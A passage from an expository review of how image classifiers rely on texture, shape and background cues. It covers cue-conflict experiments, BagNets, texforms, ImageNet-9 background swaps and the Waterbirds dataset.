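On ordinary images, all three networks cluster perfectly, with a purity of 100% and a silhouette score of 1. In each network, the embeddings have no spread within a class and the two class means lie at opposite points, as full collapse requires. RSA would give a correlation of 1 between any two of the networks, because each table of distances contains only zero and one other value. In A and C, even the distances are identical. No measurement of ordinary images that uses only labels and distances can distinguish a network that relies mainly on texture from one that relies mainly on shape.

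The conflict image separates them immediately. A and B place it with the elephants, and C places it with the cats.

Neural collapse also gives the stronger cue more influence on the decision. In a collapsed network, the readout points along the line between the class means, which for A is the direction (3, 1). The readout's score for elephant over cat is then 3 × 3t + 1 × s = 9t + s. Texture is three times as large as shape in A's embedding but has nine times as much influence on the score, because the readout's weights are proportional to the entries they multiply.

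### Gaps in the encoder and in the readout

Encoders A and B give the same answer to the conflict image, but for different reasons. A's error is a readout gap. Its embedding contains the core feature (shape, in this task), but the original readout gave that feature too little weight. A new readout with weights (0, 1) ignores texture and returns s, which is correct for every combination of cues. B's error is an encoder gap, which can be closed only by changing the encoder. B gives the cat with elephant skin exactly the same embedding as ordinary elephants, so no readout can separate them. Any weights (a, b) produce 3at, whatever the shape is.

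Neural collapse cannot show which gap a network has, because A and B both collapse fully on ordinary images. Training a new readout on those images alone would not help either, for the same reason that the probe for a cow's outline needed some cows off grass. For A, weights (a, b) give a score of (3a + b)t whenever the cues agree, so all weights with 3a + b above zero classify perfectly, and there is no basis in the data for choosing (0, 1) over the others.

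Real embeddings can fall anywhere between A and B. Suppose A's second entry were εs plus random noise with standard deviation 1. A readout that used only this entry would get the shape right 84% of the time for ε = 1 but 54% of the time for ε = 0.1, hardly better than guessing. Shape might also be present in a form that only a non-linear classifier could extract. This would still be an encoder gap for the existing kind of network, because its last step is linear.

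A network trained on CIFAR-10 with deer and trucks merged into one class still separated the two in its embedding, although telling them apart didn't help with its task. This makes it plausible that ordinary classifiers also encode information that their readouts don't use. But deer and trucks differ in many easily detected ways, and a subtle core feature might not be preserved as well when it competes with an obvious shortcut.

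Theoretical work suggests that networks often learn a shortcut instead of the intended rule. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network trained on a task where the correct rule is "exclusive or", meaning that the label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is informative alone. The data also contain a spurious cue that the network can use without combining inputs. During training, this cue competes with the correct rule and eventually suppresses it. When the spurious correlation is as strong as possible, the spurious cue always comes to dominate. In experiments, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut was easier to learn the more strongly it correlated with the correct label. Both papers concern which cue an encoder learns. Neither measures neural collapse, which can then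 form equally neat clusters from whichever cue was learned.

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares training on data with a shortcut to training on clean data, and estimates how much each layer contributes to the loss of accuracy on clean test images. Layers throughout the network contributed, shallow ones mostly by encoding the spurious cue and deep ones mostly by forgetting the core feature. An encoder gap can therefore open gradually across layers, and an early layer may still hold shape information that no readout from the final embedding could recover. Because the balance between these effects varied across datasets and network designs, the paper recommends choosing layer-specific remedies separately for each.

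### Categories from small patches

So far texture has been a single number that happens to match the class. Brendel and Bethge tested whether real local cues are rich enough to separate a thousand classes, and settled much of the question, with patch-based classifiers called BagNets. They replaced most of the 3-by-3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1-by-1 filters, so each unit in the last layer receives information from only a small patch of the image. The network computes 2,048 numbers for each patch, a linear classifier turns these into class scores, and the final scores are the averages over all patches.

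Because a BagNet's classifier is linear, averaging the patch vectors and then scoring the average gives the same result as scoring each patch and then averaging the scores. The average patch vector is therefore an embedding in the usual sense. Shuffling the vectors around the picture would not change that average, so the BagNet's clusters cannot depend on how an animal's parts fit together.

Using patches of 17 by 17 pixels, about 0.6% of the image's area, the network ranked the correct ImageNet class in its top five for 80.5% of test images, which matches AlexNet. With 33-by-33 patches, it did so for 87.6%. Random guessing would achieve 0.5%. A linear readout could reach this accuracy only if the embedding separated most classes, so local cues alone can support a lot of category structure.

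The patches that gave BagNets the most evidence for a class show what such structure can consist of. The networks recognised flamingos by their beaks, which led to confusion with storks, and used typewriter keys as evidence for handheld computers. The best evidence for a tench, a large fish, was often fingers against a greenish background, because people in the training photographs hold the fish up. Beaks and fingers have contours, so BagNets show the power of local cues in general and not of texture in the strict sense. The tench patches also show that a local cue can be spurious, although the networks largely ignored some backgrounds, such as the forest behind a deer.

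BagNets show that local cues are enough for this level of accuracy, but ordinary networks may still use other cues, so Brendel and Bethge compared the two. The class scores of the 33-pixel BagNet correlated at 0.88 with those of VGG-16. Brendel and Bethge also scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis algorithm, which keeps certain statistics of a network's internal activations but breaks up the global shape. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on the scrambled pictures, while people found many of them very hard to recognise.

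This result may be particular to VGG-16. The algorithm doesn't work for ResNet and DenseNet, for reasons that Brendel and Bethge say are not fully understood. When they masked several parts of a picture more than about 30 pixels apart, the combined effect in VGG-16 nearly equaled the sum of the individual effects, as it would in a BagNet. The parts interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks, so those networks probably combine evidence over longer distances.

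Texture in the strict sense can also be enough for a confident answer. In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) gave ImageNet classifiers synthetic pictures of textures with no object in them, and more than 25,000 received an object label with over 96% confidence. Some associations make sense, such as a waffled texture with a waffle iron. Others, such as polka dots with a shower curtain, probably reflect the photographs that happened to be in the training set. The high confidence is the informative part of the result, because a classifier with no "none of these" option has to give some object label.

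### Categories from texture and coarse form

BagNets were trained on the class labels, and accuracy is only an indirect measure of how an embedding is organised. Experiments with "texforms" measure this organisation directly, in brains as well as networks. A texform is a picture of an animal or object distorted by a texture-synthesis algorithm. The algorithm keeps the local texture and coarse form but removes clear contours, so people can no longer tell what the picture shows.

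Long, Yu and Konkle (2018), in *Mid-level visual features underlie the high-level categorical organization of the ventral stream*, studied the chain of areas in the human brain that handles object recognition. Large parts of this ventral stream respond more to animals than to inanimate objects, or more to things that are big in the real world than to small ones. Texforms, which are images that preserve an object's coarse texture and form, produced the same large-scale pattern along the whole pathway even though people could not recognise them. Measures of curvature and the middle layers of a convolutional network predicted much of the structure in the brain's responses. Long and colleagues conclude that coarse texture and form account for a substantial part of this organisation, without explicit recognition.

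In *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, Doshi and Konkle (2023) fitted a 20-by-20 grid of units to AlexNet's embeddings of 50,000 photographs, so that neighbouring units responded to similar images. They then measured how strongly each unit preferred animals to objects, and big things to small ones, using 120 greyscale pictures and a texform of each. The preference maps from the texforms and the original pictures correlated at 0.93 for animals versus objects and 0.85 for size. An untrained AlexNet lacked the large-scale organisation, so it came from training.

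The texforms show that texture and coarse form are enough to produce nearly the same map as the original pictures, so the original map doesn't by itself show that AlexNet had learned what an animal is. However, the correlations compare only the pattern of preferences, not their strength, so the texforms could have produced much weaker preferences than the originals. Animacy and size are also broad distinctions, and separating one breed of dog from another may need more detail than a texform keeps.

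A texform can also carry information about the category. In *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization*, Kramer, Chen and colleagues (2023) report that people can sort texforms into animals and objects, or big and small things, without being able to identify them. *Deep Residual Network Predicts Cortical Representation and Organization of Visual Features* reports a similar pattern in a model that predicts human brain responses from the layers of a ResNet. The predicted responses formed separate groups for living things, other objects and background scenes when the input came from the middle layers, but not when it came from only the first layer.

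Texture and coarse form are unlikely to fully explain category preferences, at least in the human brain. In *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex*, Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen compared animate and inanimate objects closely matched for shape and simple visual features, and still found regions that responded more strongly to one or the other. Coarse form is unlikely to explain this difference, which leaves either the category itself or some surface cue that the matching did not remove.

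## Experiments that set texture against shape

Geirhos and colleagues, who made the cat with elephant skin, created more than a thousand pictures in which shape and texture indicate different categories, and showed them to people and to networks. The experiment became the standard test of texture bias, and in much of the later work researchers either repeat it with other networks or dispute what it measures.

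### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues first tested networks on pictures with some cues removed. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle and truck, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The animal textures were patches of skin or fur. For manufactured objects, many of which have no distinctive surface, they used pictures of many copies of the same object crowded together. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. When they reduced the objects to black silhouettes or line drawings, the networks did much worse than people. But the networks were trained on photographs, not line drawings, so they may have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar, regardless of how they use shape.

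They therefore combined the two cues in one picture by style transfer, which uses a network trained to classify images. The algorithm adjusts a picture step by step to bring the network's internal responses at each position closer to its responses to the object photograph, which preserves the layout. At the same time, it brings the correlations between responses, taken over the whole picture, closer to those for the texture picture, which carries over the surface pattern without its layout. They made five pictures for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all, and excluded the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

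An ImageNet classifier scores 1,000 classes, so the researchers used WordNet to assign these to the 16 categories, counting "tabby cat" as cat, for example. They ignored classes that belonged to none of the 16. Ten people took the same test. They saw each picture for about a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern meant to cut short the brain's processing of it. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

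If n_s answers match the shape category and n_t match the texture category, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50 had 22.1%, VGG-16 17.2%, GoogLeNet 31.2% and AlexNet 42.9%.

The shape-bias formula leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture category. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) report the two rates separately. Their standard ResNet-50 chose the shape category for 11.7% of the pictures and the texture category for 48.4%, so its shape bias was 11.7/60.1, or 19.5%. About 40% of its answers matched neither category, so texture made up about 80% of the answers the formula counts but fewer than half of all answers.

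Ten other people were told to ignore the shapes and name the textures, but they still mostly chose shapes. Hermann and colleagues reanalyzed these data and found that only 14.2% of the answers named the right texture, compared with 6.25% expected from guessing. Perhaps people can't help seeing shapes, or perhaps many of the textures are hard to identify, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

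### What training does to the balance

To find out whether the network's design or its training data caused the preference, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that its surface pattern no longer predicted its class. Tests with a BagNet, the patch-based classifier described earlier, confirmed that local cues had become almost useless. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, it ranked the correct class in its top five for 70.0% of ordinary photographs but only 10.0% of repainted ones, even after training on repainted ones.

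An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs scored 79.0% by the same measure, and its shape bias on the cue-conflict pictures rose from 22% to 81%. The network is unlikely to have just learned features specific to the test pictures, because the repainting used a different style-transfer algorithm. It also did fairly well on ordinary photographs, scoring 82.6%. The standard network, trained on ordinary photographs, scored 92.9% on them but only 16.4% on repainted ones.

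Hermann and colleagues reached the same conclusion about design with a different experiment. They trained new networks on pictures with conflicting cues, once with the shapes as labels and once with the textures. One set of pictures showed large letters made of small letters, so the two cues differed only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so convolutional networks can evidently learn shape when the labels require it.

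Something in ordinary ImageNet training must then favour texture, and part of it is a routine step called random cropping. The network sees a different rectangle cut from each photograph every time, which may cover as little as 8% of it. A crop that small may show an elephant's flank without its outline. Hermann and colleagues changed the cropping and added random distortions of colour, blur and noise, with these results for ResNet-50:

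| Training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Centre crops only | 16.3% | 41.1% | 42.6% | 28.4% | 70.7% |
| Random crops with distortions | 20.1% | 35.5% | 44.4% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| The same, with crops covering at least 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 40.2% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
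| The same, with stronger distortions and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 38.4% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Shape answers more than tripled from the first row to the last, so the network got better at naming the shapes in these pictures. Its accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes also rose, from 22.4% to 30.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 percentage points, which suggests that texture is useful for classifying them. Replacing convolution with a form of attention, by contrast, made little difference to the shape bias (20.2% against 23.2%).

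### Too much texture in the pictures

Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the object's shape occupies only part of it. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) tested whether the area a feature covers affects a network's preference for it. They trained a small ResNet on artificial pictures that each contained two features from a set of plain shapes, textures and coloured discs, then tested it on pictures that combined features from different classes. The network tended to classify these pictures by whichever feature covered more pixels, and when they swapped the sizes, the preferences reversed. With size controlled, they found no strong preference for shape, texture or colour.

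They then edited the cue-conflict pictures and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on them without retraining it. Its shape bias rose from 21.4% on the originals to 66.3% when they painted the background white, and to 87.7% when they also shrank the object to half its width. Shrinking the object raises shape bias because halving its width halves the length of its outline but cuts its textured area to a quarter.

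These increases reflect a real change in the answers. Wolff and Wolff also report how many pictures received either a shape or a texture answer, so the two rates can be calculated separately. With the white background, shape answers rose from about 14% of all pictures to 44%, while texture answers fell from about 52% to 22%. However, a white background not only removes texture but also gives the object a clean outline that few photographs have. The shape bias was 55.2% with a landscape behind the object, which is closer to an ordinary photograph.

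Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) made a similar change in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, but they measured embeddings instead of answers. They borrowed the design from experiments in which a child hears a new name for an object and chooses which of two other objects has the same name. Each trial used three pictures: an anchor, one with the anchor's shape in another texture, and one with the anchor's texture on another shape. A trial counted as a shape choice if the anchor's embedding had a higher cosine similarity to the shape match than to the texture match, and no trial had to be discarded.

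A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet made shape choices in only 2% of trials with the original pictures. As the researchers faded the background to white, this rose to just over half. A vision transformer and CLIP reached 70 to 80%. Results on the usual classification test followed a very similar pattern.

A ResNet-50 with random weights also showed a strong shape bias, which makes the triplet results harder to interpret. The shape match always had the same silhouette in the same place as the anchor, so overlapping pixels could have made their embeddings similar. To test this, Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions, and every network still matched by shape more often than by texture. But the silhouettes were still identical, so the test shows that the networks responded to a particular outline, not that they would group two cats in different poses.

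In an earlier control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled the silhouettes of objects with textures instead of using style transfer, and the networks' preference for texture was weaker. ResNet-50's measured shape bias of about 20% depends on the pictures as well as the network, and texture has a large advantage in the set used to measure it.

### Cues that nobody recognises

A conflict is also a fair test only if both cues are recognisable. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people to name both the shape and the texture in the original cue-conflict pictures. Participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. The texture score was higher than the 14.2% in the earlier experiment, probably in part because these participants first saw examples of every class.

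Networks did worse. When Kim and colleagues took each network's first choice among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the pictures on average and the texture in 21%. Restricting the choice to the test's categories raised these figures to 20% and 30%, because a network whose first choice is "rabbit" and second choice is "cat" is then counted as answering "cat" if "rabbit" isn't on the list.

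The restriction doesn't create the preference for texture, which looks stronger without it. On the full list, the average network's texture answers outnumber its shape answers by about five to one, compared with three to two on the restricted list. However, three-quarters of its first choices on the full list match neither cue.

Kim and colleagues also object to the ratio in the shape-bias formula. A network that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that names 80% and 20%. Earlier experiments provide real examples. Hermann and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that had learned its features by predicting how far photographs had been rotated. Its shape bias was 32.3%, against 21.9% for a comparable network trained on labels, but it named hardly more shapes (14.2% against 13.5%) and far fewer textures. When Wolff and Wolff shrank the objects on white backgrounds from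 half size to a quarter, the shape bias rose from 87.7% to 89.1%, while shape answers fell from about 50% of the pictures to 38%.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement collection called REFINED-BIAS, with one cue per picture. For shape, they separated the object from its background, blurred its surface and drew the remaining contours in white on black. For texture, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. Convolutional networks, choosing from all 1,000 classes, recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures.

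The score also changed. Sensitivity to a cue is now the average of 1/r, where r is the correct class's rank in the network's output, so a correct class ranked second scores 1/2. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of texture and shape sensitivity. By this measure, a standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, which is nearly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the original test.

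The 0.49 depends heavily on the choice of classes. The shape pictures come from ten classes with distinctive forms, such as hourglasses, and the texture pictures from ten others with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries. A network that recognises hourglass outlines about as well as strawberry skin could still classify an animal by its skin when both skin and outline are visible. Kim and colleagues found that less distinctive classes gave mixed results, and they judged their test partly by whether known training methods had the effects they expected. White contours on black are also as unlike photographs as the line drawings that Geirhos and colleagues set aside. REFINED-BIAS is good evidence that standard networks can recognise some shapes without texture. It is weaker evidence about which cue they rely on when shape and texture conflict, because it contains no images of that kind.

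### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues did not use images whose texture and shape conflict. They argue that such images show which cue is more salient, and that a network may depend on a different cue in ordinary photographs. They also suspect that the icons in the human experiment biased people towards shape, because each icon was a small silhouette.

Their experiment used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories, chosen mostly because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence. They made four altered versions of each:

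- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the tiles.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a six-by-six grid.
- To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people classified the pictures by clicking on written names, with a "not clear" button for pictures they couldn't recognise. The score is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals.

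A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy with reduced texture, 83% with global shape disrupted, and only 28% with local shape disrupted. People kept 98%, 97% and 76%, respectively. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture.

Burgert and colleagues' comparison was uneven because their alterations removed more of the shape than of the texture. By their own measures, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* equalised the losses and found the opposite ranking. Shuffling also adds straight edges to the picture, with ten cuts across a six-by-six grid and four across a three-by-three one. These edges may cause some of the drop from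 83% to 28%.

Texture matters more when the classes are finer. A classifier may need fur texture to tell dog breeds apart, for example, but hardly needs it to tell a bear from a truck. In a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy with reduced texture and 24% with local shape disrupted. Disrupting local shape still reduced accuracy more than reducing texture did in 88% of the classes, but the loss from reducing texture was nearly twice as large as with 16 categories.

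The features a network relies on also depend on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained the same network design on five datasets of aerial and satellite images, where many classes are patterns of fields or houses. Reducing texture lowered accuracy substantially on all five. On most of the medical datasets, the network depended heavily on colour.

### How a network can prefer one cue and rely on another

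Encoder A from the earlier example, with its score of 9t + s for elephant over cat, always follows texture when texture and shape conflict, so its shape bias is 0%. But if an experimenter removes the texture from ordinary pictures, its accuracy doesn't fall, because t becomes 0 and the remaining shape term, s, is right every time.

A network can also prefer texture in conflict pictures but rely more on shape in ordinary photographs. Suppose it gives a category 2 points for the right shape and 1 point for each unit of the right texture, while some rival category always has 1.5 points. An ordinary photograph contains one unit of texture, so the correct category gets 3 points. It still wins with 2 points if the texture is removed, but loses with 1 if the shape is removed. A conflict picture with texture all over the background contains three units of texture, so the texture category gets 3 points,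 the shape category gets 2, and the network answers with the texture category.

A conflict experiment compares the strength of two cues in whatever amounts the image contains them. A suppression experiment suppresses one cue and tests whether the others are enough. Neither result can be calculated from the other, and a network with many redundant cues may lose little when any one is removed. Burgert and colleagues partly addressed this problem by suppressing two cues at once. Networks did best when only shape remained, worse when only texture remained, and very poorly when only colour remained.

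Both kinds of experiment are consistent with standard convolutional networks relying heavily on local structure. In the three-by-three grid, each tile is about 75 pixels wide, large enough for a head or a wheel, and the network still classifies images quite well when the tiles are shuffled. It fails when the tiles are half as wide and split such parts. The contours and silhouette fragments in the "texture" of the cue-conflict pictures are about the same size or smaller, so a network that uses them as evidence would often give the texture answer.

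The original claim that these networks weigh texture above everything else has not held up well, and neither has the idea that convolution itself is responsible. But calling the networks shape-based in the human sense would go too far, because people lost far less accuracy than the networks did on the same shuffled pictures.

### Newer encoders

In 2025, Burgert and colleagues reported how much accuracy a range of newer networks kept on the 16 categories. The networks included the convolutional networks ConvNeXtV2 and EfficientNet and the vision transformers ViT, DeiT and Swin.

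| Classifier | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| Swin | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% |
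| CLIP (ViT) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

Modern training more than doubled the performance that the same ResNet-50 architecture retained when local shape was disrupted, so training explains much of the difference between old and new networks. Some of the gain may be specific to the test, because modern training methods alter pictures in ways that resemble shuffling tiles, such as blanking out parts of them. EfficientNet did slightly worse than the basic ResNet-50, even though it is newer. CLIP's results were closest to people's, perhaps because it learned from captions, but it also learned from far more pictures.

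Kim and colleagues tested three encoders from OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, and three from DINOv2, each with a new linear readout trained on ImageNet. All six had a statistically significant preference for shape on REFINED-BIAS, but only one of the three OpenCLIP encoders had one on the original cue-conflict pictures. Whether an encoder shows a significant preference can therefore depend on the benchmark, and significance doesn't measure the size of the preference.

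### What a texture answer implies about the embedding

All these scores except those from Tartaglini and colleagues' triplets are based on network outputs, which constrain the embedding only loosely. A network classifies a picture as "Indian elephant" when the picture's embedding lies on that class's side of the boundary with each of the other 999 classes. This region is unbounded, so the embedding may be far from that of every elephant photograph. In a fully collapsed network, it would still be closer to the elephant mean than to any other class mean, but standard ImageNet networks do not fully collapse.

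A test that allows only 16 categories shows even less about where an embedding lies. An "elephant" answer means only that the elephant classes together scored higher than the classes of any of the other 15 categories. The embedding may lie in the region of a class that isn't on the list, and it must for many of the pictures where the model's first choice among all its classes matched neither shape nor texture.

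For each cue-conflict picture, Hermann and colleagues found the five nearest others in the embedding of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and recorded whether those neighbours matched its texture category, its shape category, both or neither. They excluded pictures made from the same object photograph or the same texture picture, so that a match could not come from a shared source. The neighbours matched the texture category for 60.5% of the pictures, the shape category for 4.3%, both for 2.2% and neither for 33.0%. Roughly nine in ten of the eligible pictures match neither category, so five random neighbours would almost always give "neither".

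In this network, then, texture already dominates the distances between embeddings before the readout assigns scores. This agrees with Tartaglini and colleagues, who found 2% shape choices with the original pictures. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, by contrast, well before the embedding, texture and shape matches were almost equally common (12.6% and 10.2%), although the network's final answers favoured texture by more than two to one.

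Texture can dominate the distances without erasing shape, as encoder A showed. Hermann and colleagues could still decode shape from the late layers of networks that classified images by texture. Both neighbour measurements also compare cue-conflict pictures only with each other. They show that pictures of two animals with elephant skin lie close together in the embedding of a standard ResNet-50, but not whether either picture lies among photographs of real elephants.

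## Experiments that change the background or plant a false cue

Texture and shape are both part of the object, so it is debatable which a network should use. The background usually isn't part of the object, but it can still influence the answer, as when a classifier fails to recognise a cow because the cow is on a beach. Researchers have studied this influence by swapping backgrounds between photographs, training networks on data with a planted link between background and class, and searching trained networks for cues that trigger a class by themselves.

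### Sufficient, necessary and helpful cues

A cue is sufficient for an answer if the classifier gives that answer when the picture contains the cue but not the object. It is necessary if the classifier stops giving that answer when the cue is removed but the object stays. A cue can also raise the score of the right class without being either.

In the toy network with a cow score of 2g + 0.5s and a camel score of 1, grass is both sufficient and necessary for the answer "cow". Suppose instead that the cow score is g + 2s and the camel score is 1.5. The cow score is then 2 with a clear outline and no grass, and 1 with grass and no outline, so grass is only helpful. But whether a cue is necessary depends on how good the other evidence in the picture is. If fog hides half the outline (s = 0.5), the cow score is 2 on grass and 1 on sand, so grass is necessary for that picture.

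Swapping an image's background removes the original and adds another, which may be evidence for a different class. A network can therefore fail after the swap even if it would have recognised the object against a blank wall, so failure alone doesn't show that it needed the original background.

### Swapped backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad groups: dogs, birds, vehicles, reptiles, carnivores, insects, instruments, primates and fish. To make the ImageNet-9 dataset, they cut the objects out of 450 test photographs per group with an automatic segmentation algorithm, discarded the bad cut-outs by hand, and pasted the rest onto other backgrounds. In 2026, *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* applied ImageNet-9 to 72 models. It scored networks with 1,000 classes by adding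 up the probabilities of the ImageNet classes in each group.

Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs from the nine groups, with these results:

| Test picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from the same group | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random group | 75.6% |
| Object on a background from one fixed wrong group | 71.2% |
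| Object on black | 84.1% |
| Background without the object | 43.6% |
| Random guessing | 11.1% |

Pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, and accuracy fell by 6.4 percentage points even when the new background came from the same group. Xiao and colleagues therefore measure background reliance as the difference in accuracy between same-group and random backgrounds, here 14.3 points. Accuracy fell by 12 points with a black background, less than with a random one, so a misleading background reduced accuracy more than a missing one. Bersch and colleagues found a similar drop with a black background and 1,000 classes.

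To make the background-only pictures, Xiao and colleagues covered the rectangle around the object with strips of the surrounding background. The network classified 43.6% of these pictures correctly, so the background is sufficient for many pictures, at least for choosing among nine groups. Part of this score may come from the size of the covered rectangle, which carries some information about the object. A network trained only on objects against black, which had never learned from backgrounds, still reached about 23%.

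Xiao and colleagues also claim that networks need the background to classify about 35% of the pictures. They counted the pictures that a network classified correctly in the original but wrongly with a random background. This figure probably overstates how often networks need the background. It comes from a network with less training data, whose accuracy fell from 86.0% to 53.6% with random backgrounds. Its accuracy also fell to 73.8% with backgrounds from the same class, so more than a third of the fall happened without any change in the class that the background suggested. For the better-trained network in the table, the same count must lie between 21% and 24%, because its accuracy fell by 20.7 points and it misclassified only 24.4% of the pictures with random backgrounds.

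Xiao and colleagues searched for the worst background for each object and found that 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made the network answer with the background's group. One insect background did this to 52% of the objects that were not insects. In unaltered photographs, however, they found that the background misled the network in about 3% of cases.

Networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes relied less on backgrounds than networks trained on the nine groups. Their accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points between same-group and random backgrounds, compared with 13 to 22 points for the nine-group networks. When Xiao and colleagues increased the number of training classes from 9 to 144, the gap between the two backgrounds shrank by only 2.3 points, although finer classes might be expected to force a network to use the object, since most dog breeds appear in similar places. Larger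 training sets made hardly any difference, and Xiao and colleagues leave open why the 1,000-class networks relied less on backgrounds.

Adding noise avoids the problem of contradictory backgrounds. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (Moayeri, 2022) reports that noise on the object usually hurts accuracy more than noise on the background. There were exceptions even among highly accurate networks, including pictures where background noise did much more harm.

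### Waterbirds and a planted correlation

ImageNet's correlations between object and background come from how the photographers took their pictures. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues chose the correlation themselves. They cut birds out of labelled photographs and classed seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, as "waterbirds" and the rest as "landbirds". They pasted each bird onto a background of water (an ocean or lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class had the matching background.

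| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Sagawa and colleagues give a total of 4,795 images and say the smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land. *ExMap* (2024) lists all four group sizes, which fit the 95% rule. Some later papers assign the sizes to the wrong groups. For example, *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) lists 56 landbirds on water and 3,498 waterbirds on water, which contradicts the original description.

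In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and it reached an average test accuracy of 97.3% but only 60.0% in the worst group. They weighted each group in the average by its share of the training set, so a rule that used only the background would still average 95.0%, while scoring 0% in the worst group.

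The network had classified all its training images correctly, including the 56 exceptions. It probably memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning a rule about birds that would work on new images. When a strong penalty on large weights kept it from fitting the training data so closely, worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%. After a single pass through the training data, it was 6.7%, close to what the background rule would give. Some of these errors may have another cause. Only 23% of the training birds are waterbirds, so the network may predict the more common class when an image gives little evidence for either.

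The planted background therefore helps on the 95% of pictures where it matches the bird and hurts on the rest. It isn't always necessary, since the network classified most of the worst group correctly without a matching background. Sagawa and colleagues did not test backgrounds without birds, so their experiment gives only indirect evidence of what the background can do alone.

The same 4,795 images contain enough information about birds to do much better. Group distributionally robust optimisation trains a network to minimise the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. With settings chosen to maximise worst-group accuracy on separate images, it reached 91.4% in the worst group, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. The method requires a group label for every training image. Because it retrains the whole network, it doesn't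 show whether the ordinary network's embedding already contained the missing information, which retraining only the readout can test.

By planting a cue, researchers can measure how networks respond to a correlation of known strength, but they can't learn which correlations an ordinary training set contains or how strong those are.

### Searching ImageNet for cues

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for cues that nobody had planted. For each training image in a class, they multiplied each embedding entry by its readout weight for that class, giving the products that make up the class's score. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to these products across the class's training images. This splits the score into a constant plus one contribution per direction. The directions describe the spread within the class's cluster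 after each embedding entry is rescaled by its readout weight. One direction for "hummingbird" separated photographs with a bird feeder from the others.

To see what each direction represented, Neuhaus and colleagues slightly altered a plain grey picture to maximise that direction's contribution. In most networks this produces meaningless noise, so they used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes, for which the method produces recognisable pictures. For each class, they took the 128 directions with the greatest variance and kept the ten whose pictures got the highest confidence for the class. A person then looked at these pictures, the five training images with the strongest contributions, and heatmaps of the relevant regions. If all of them indicated something other than the class object, the direction counted as spurious.

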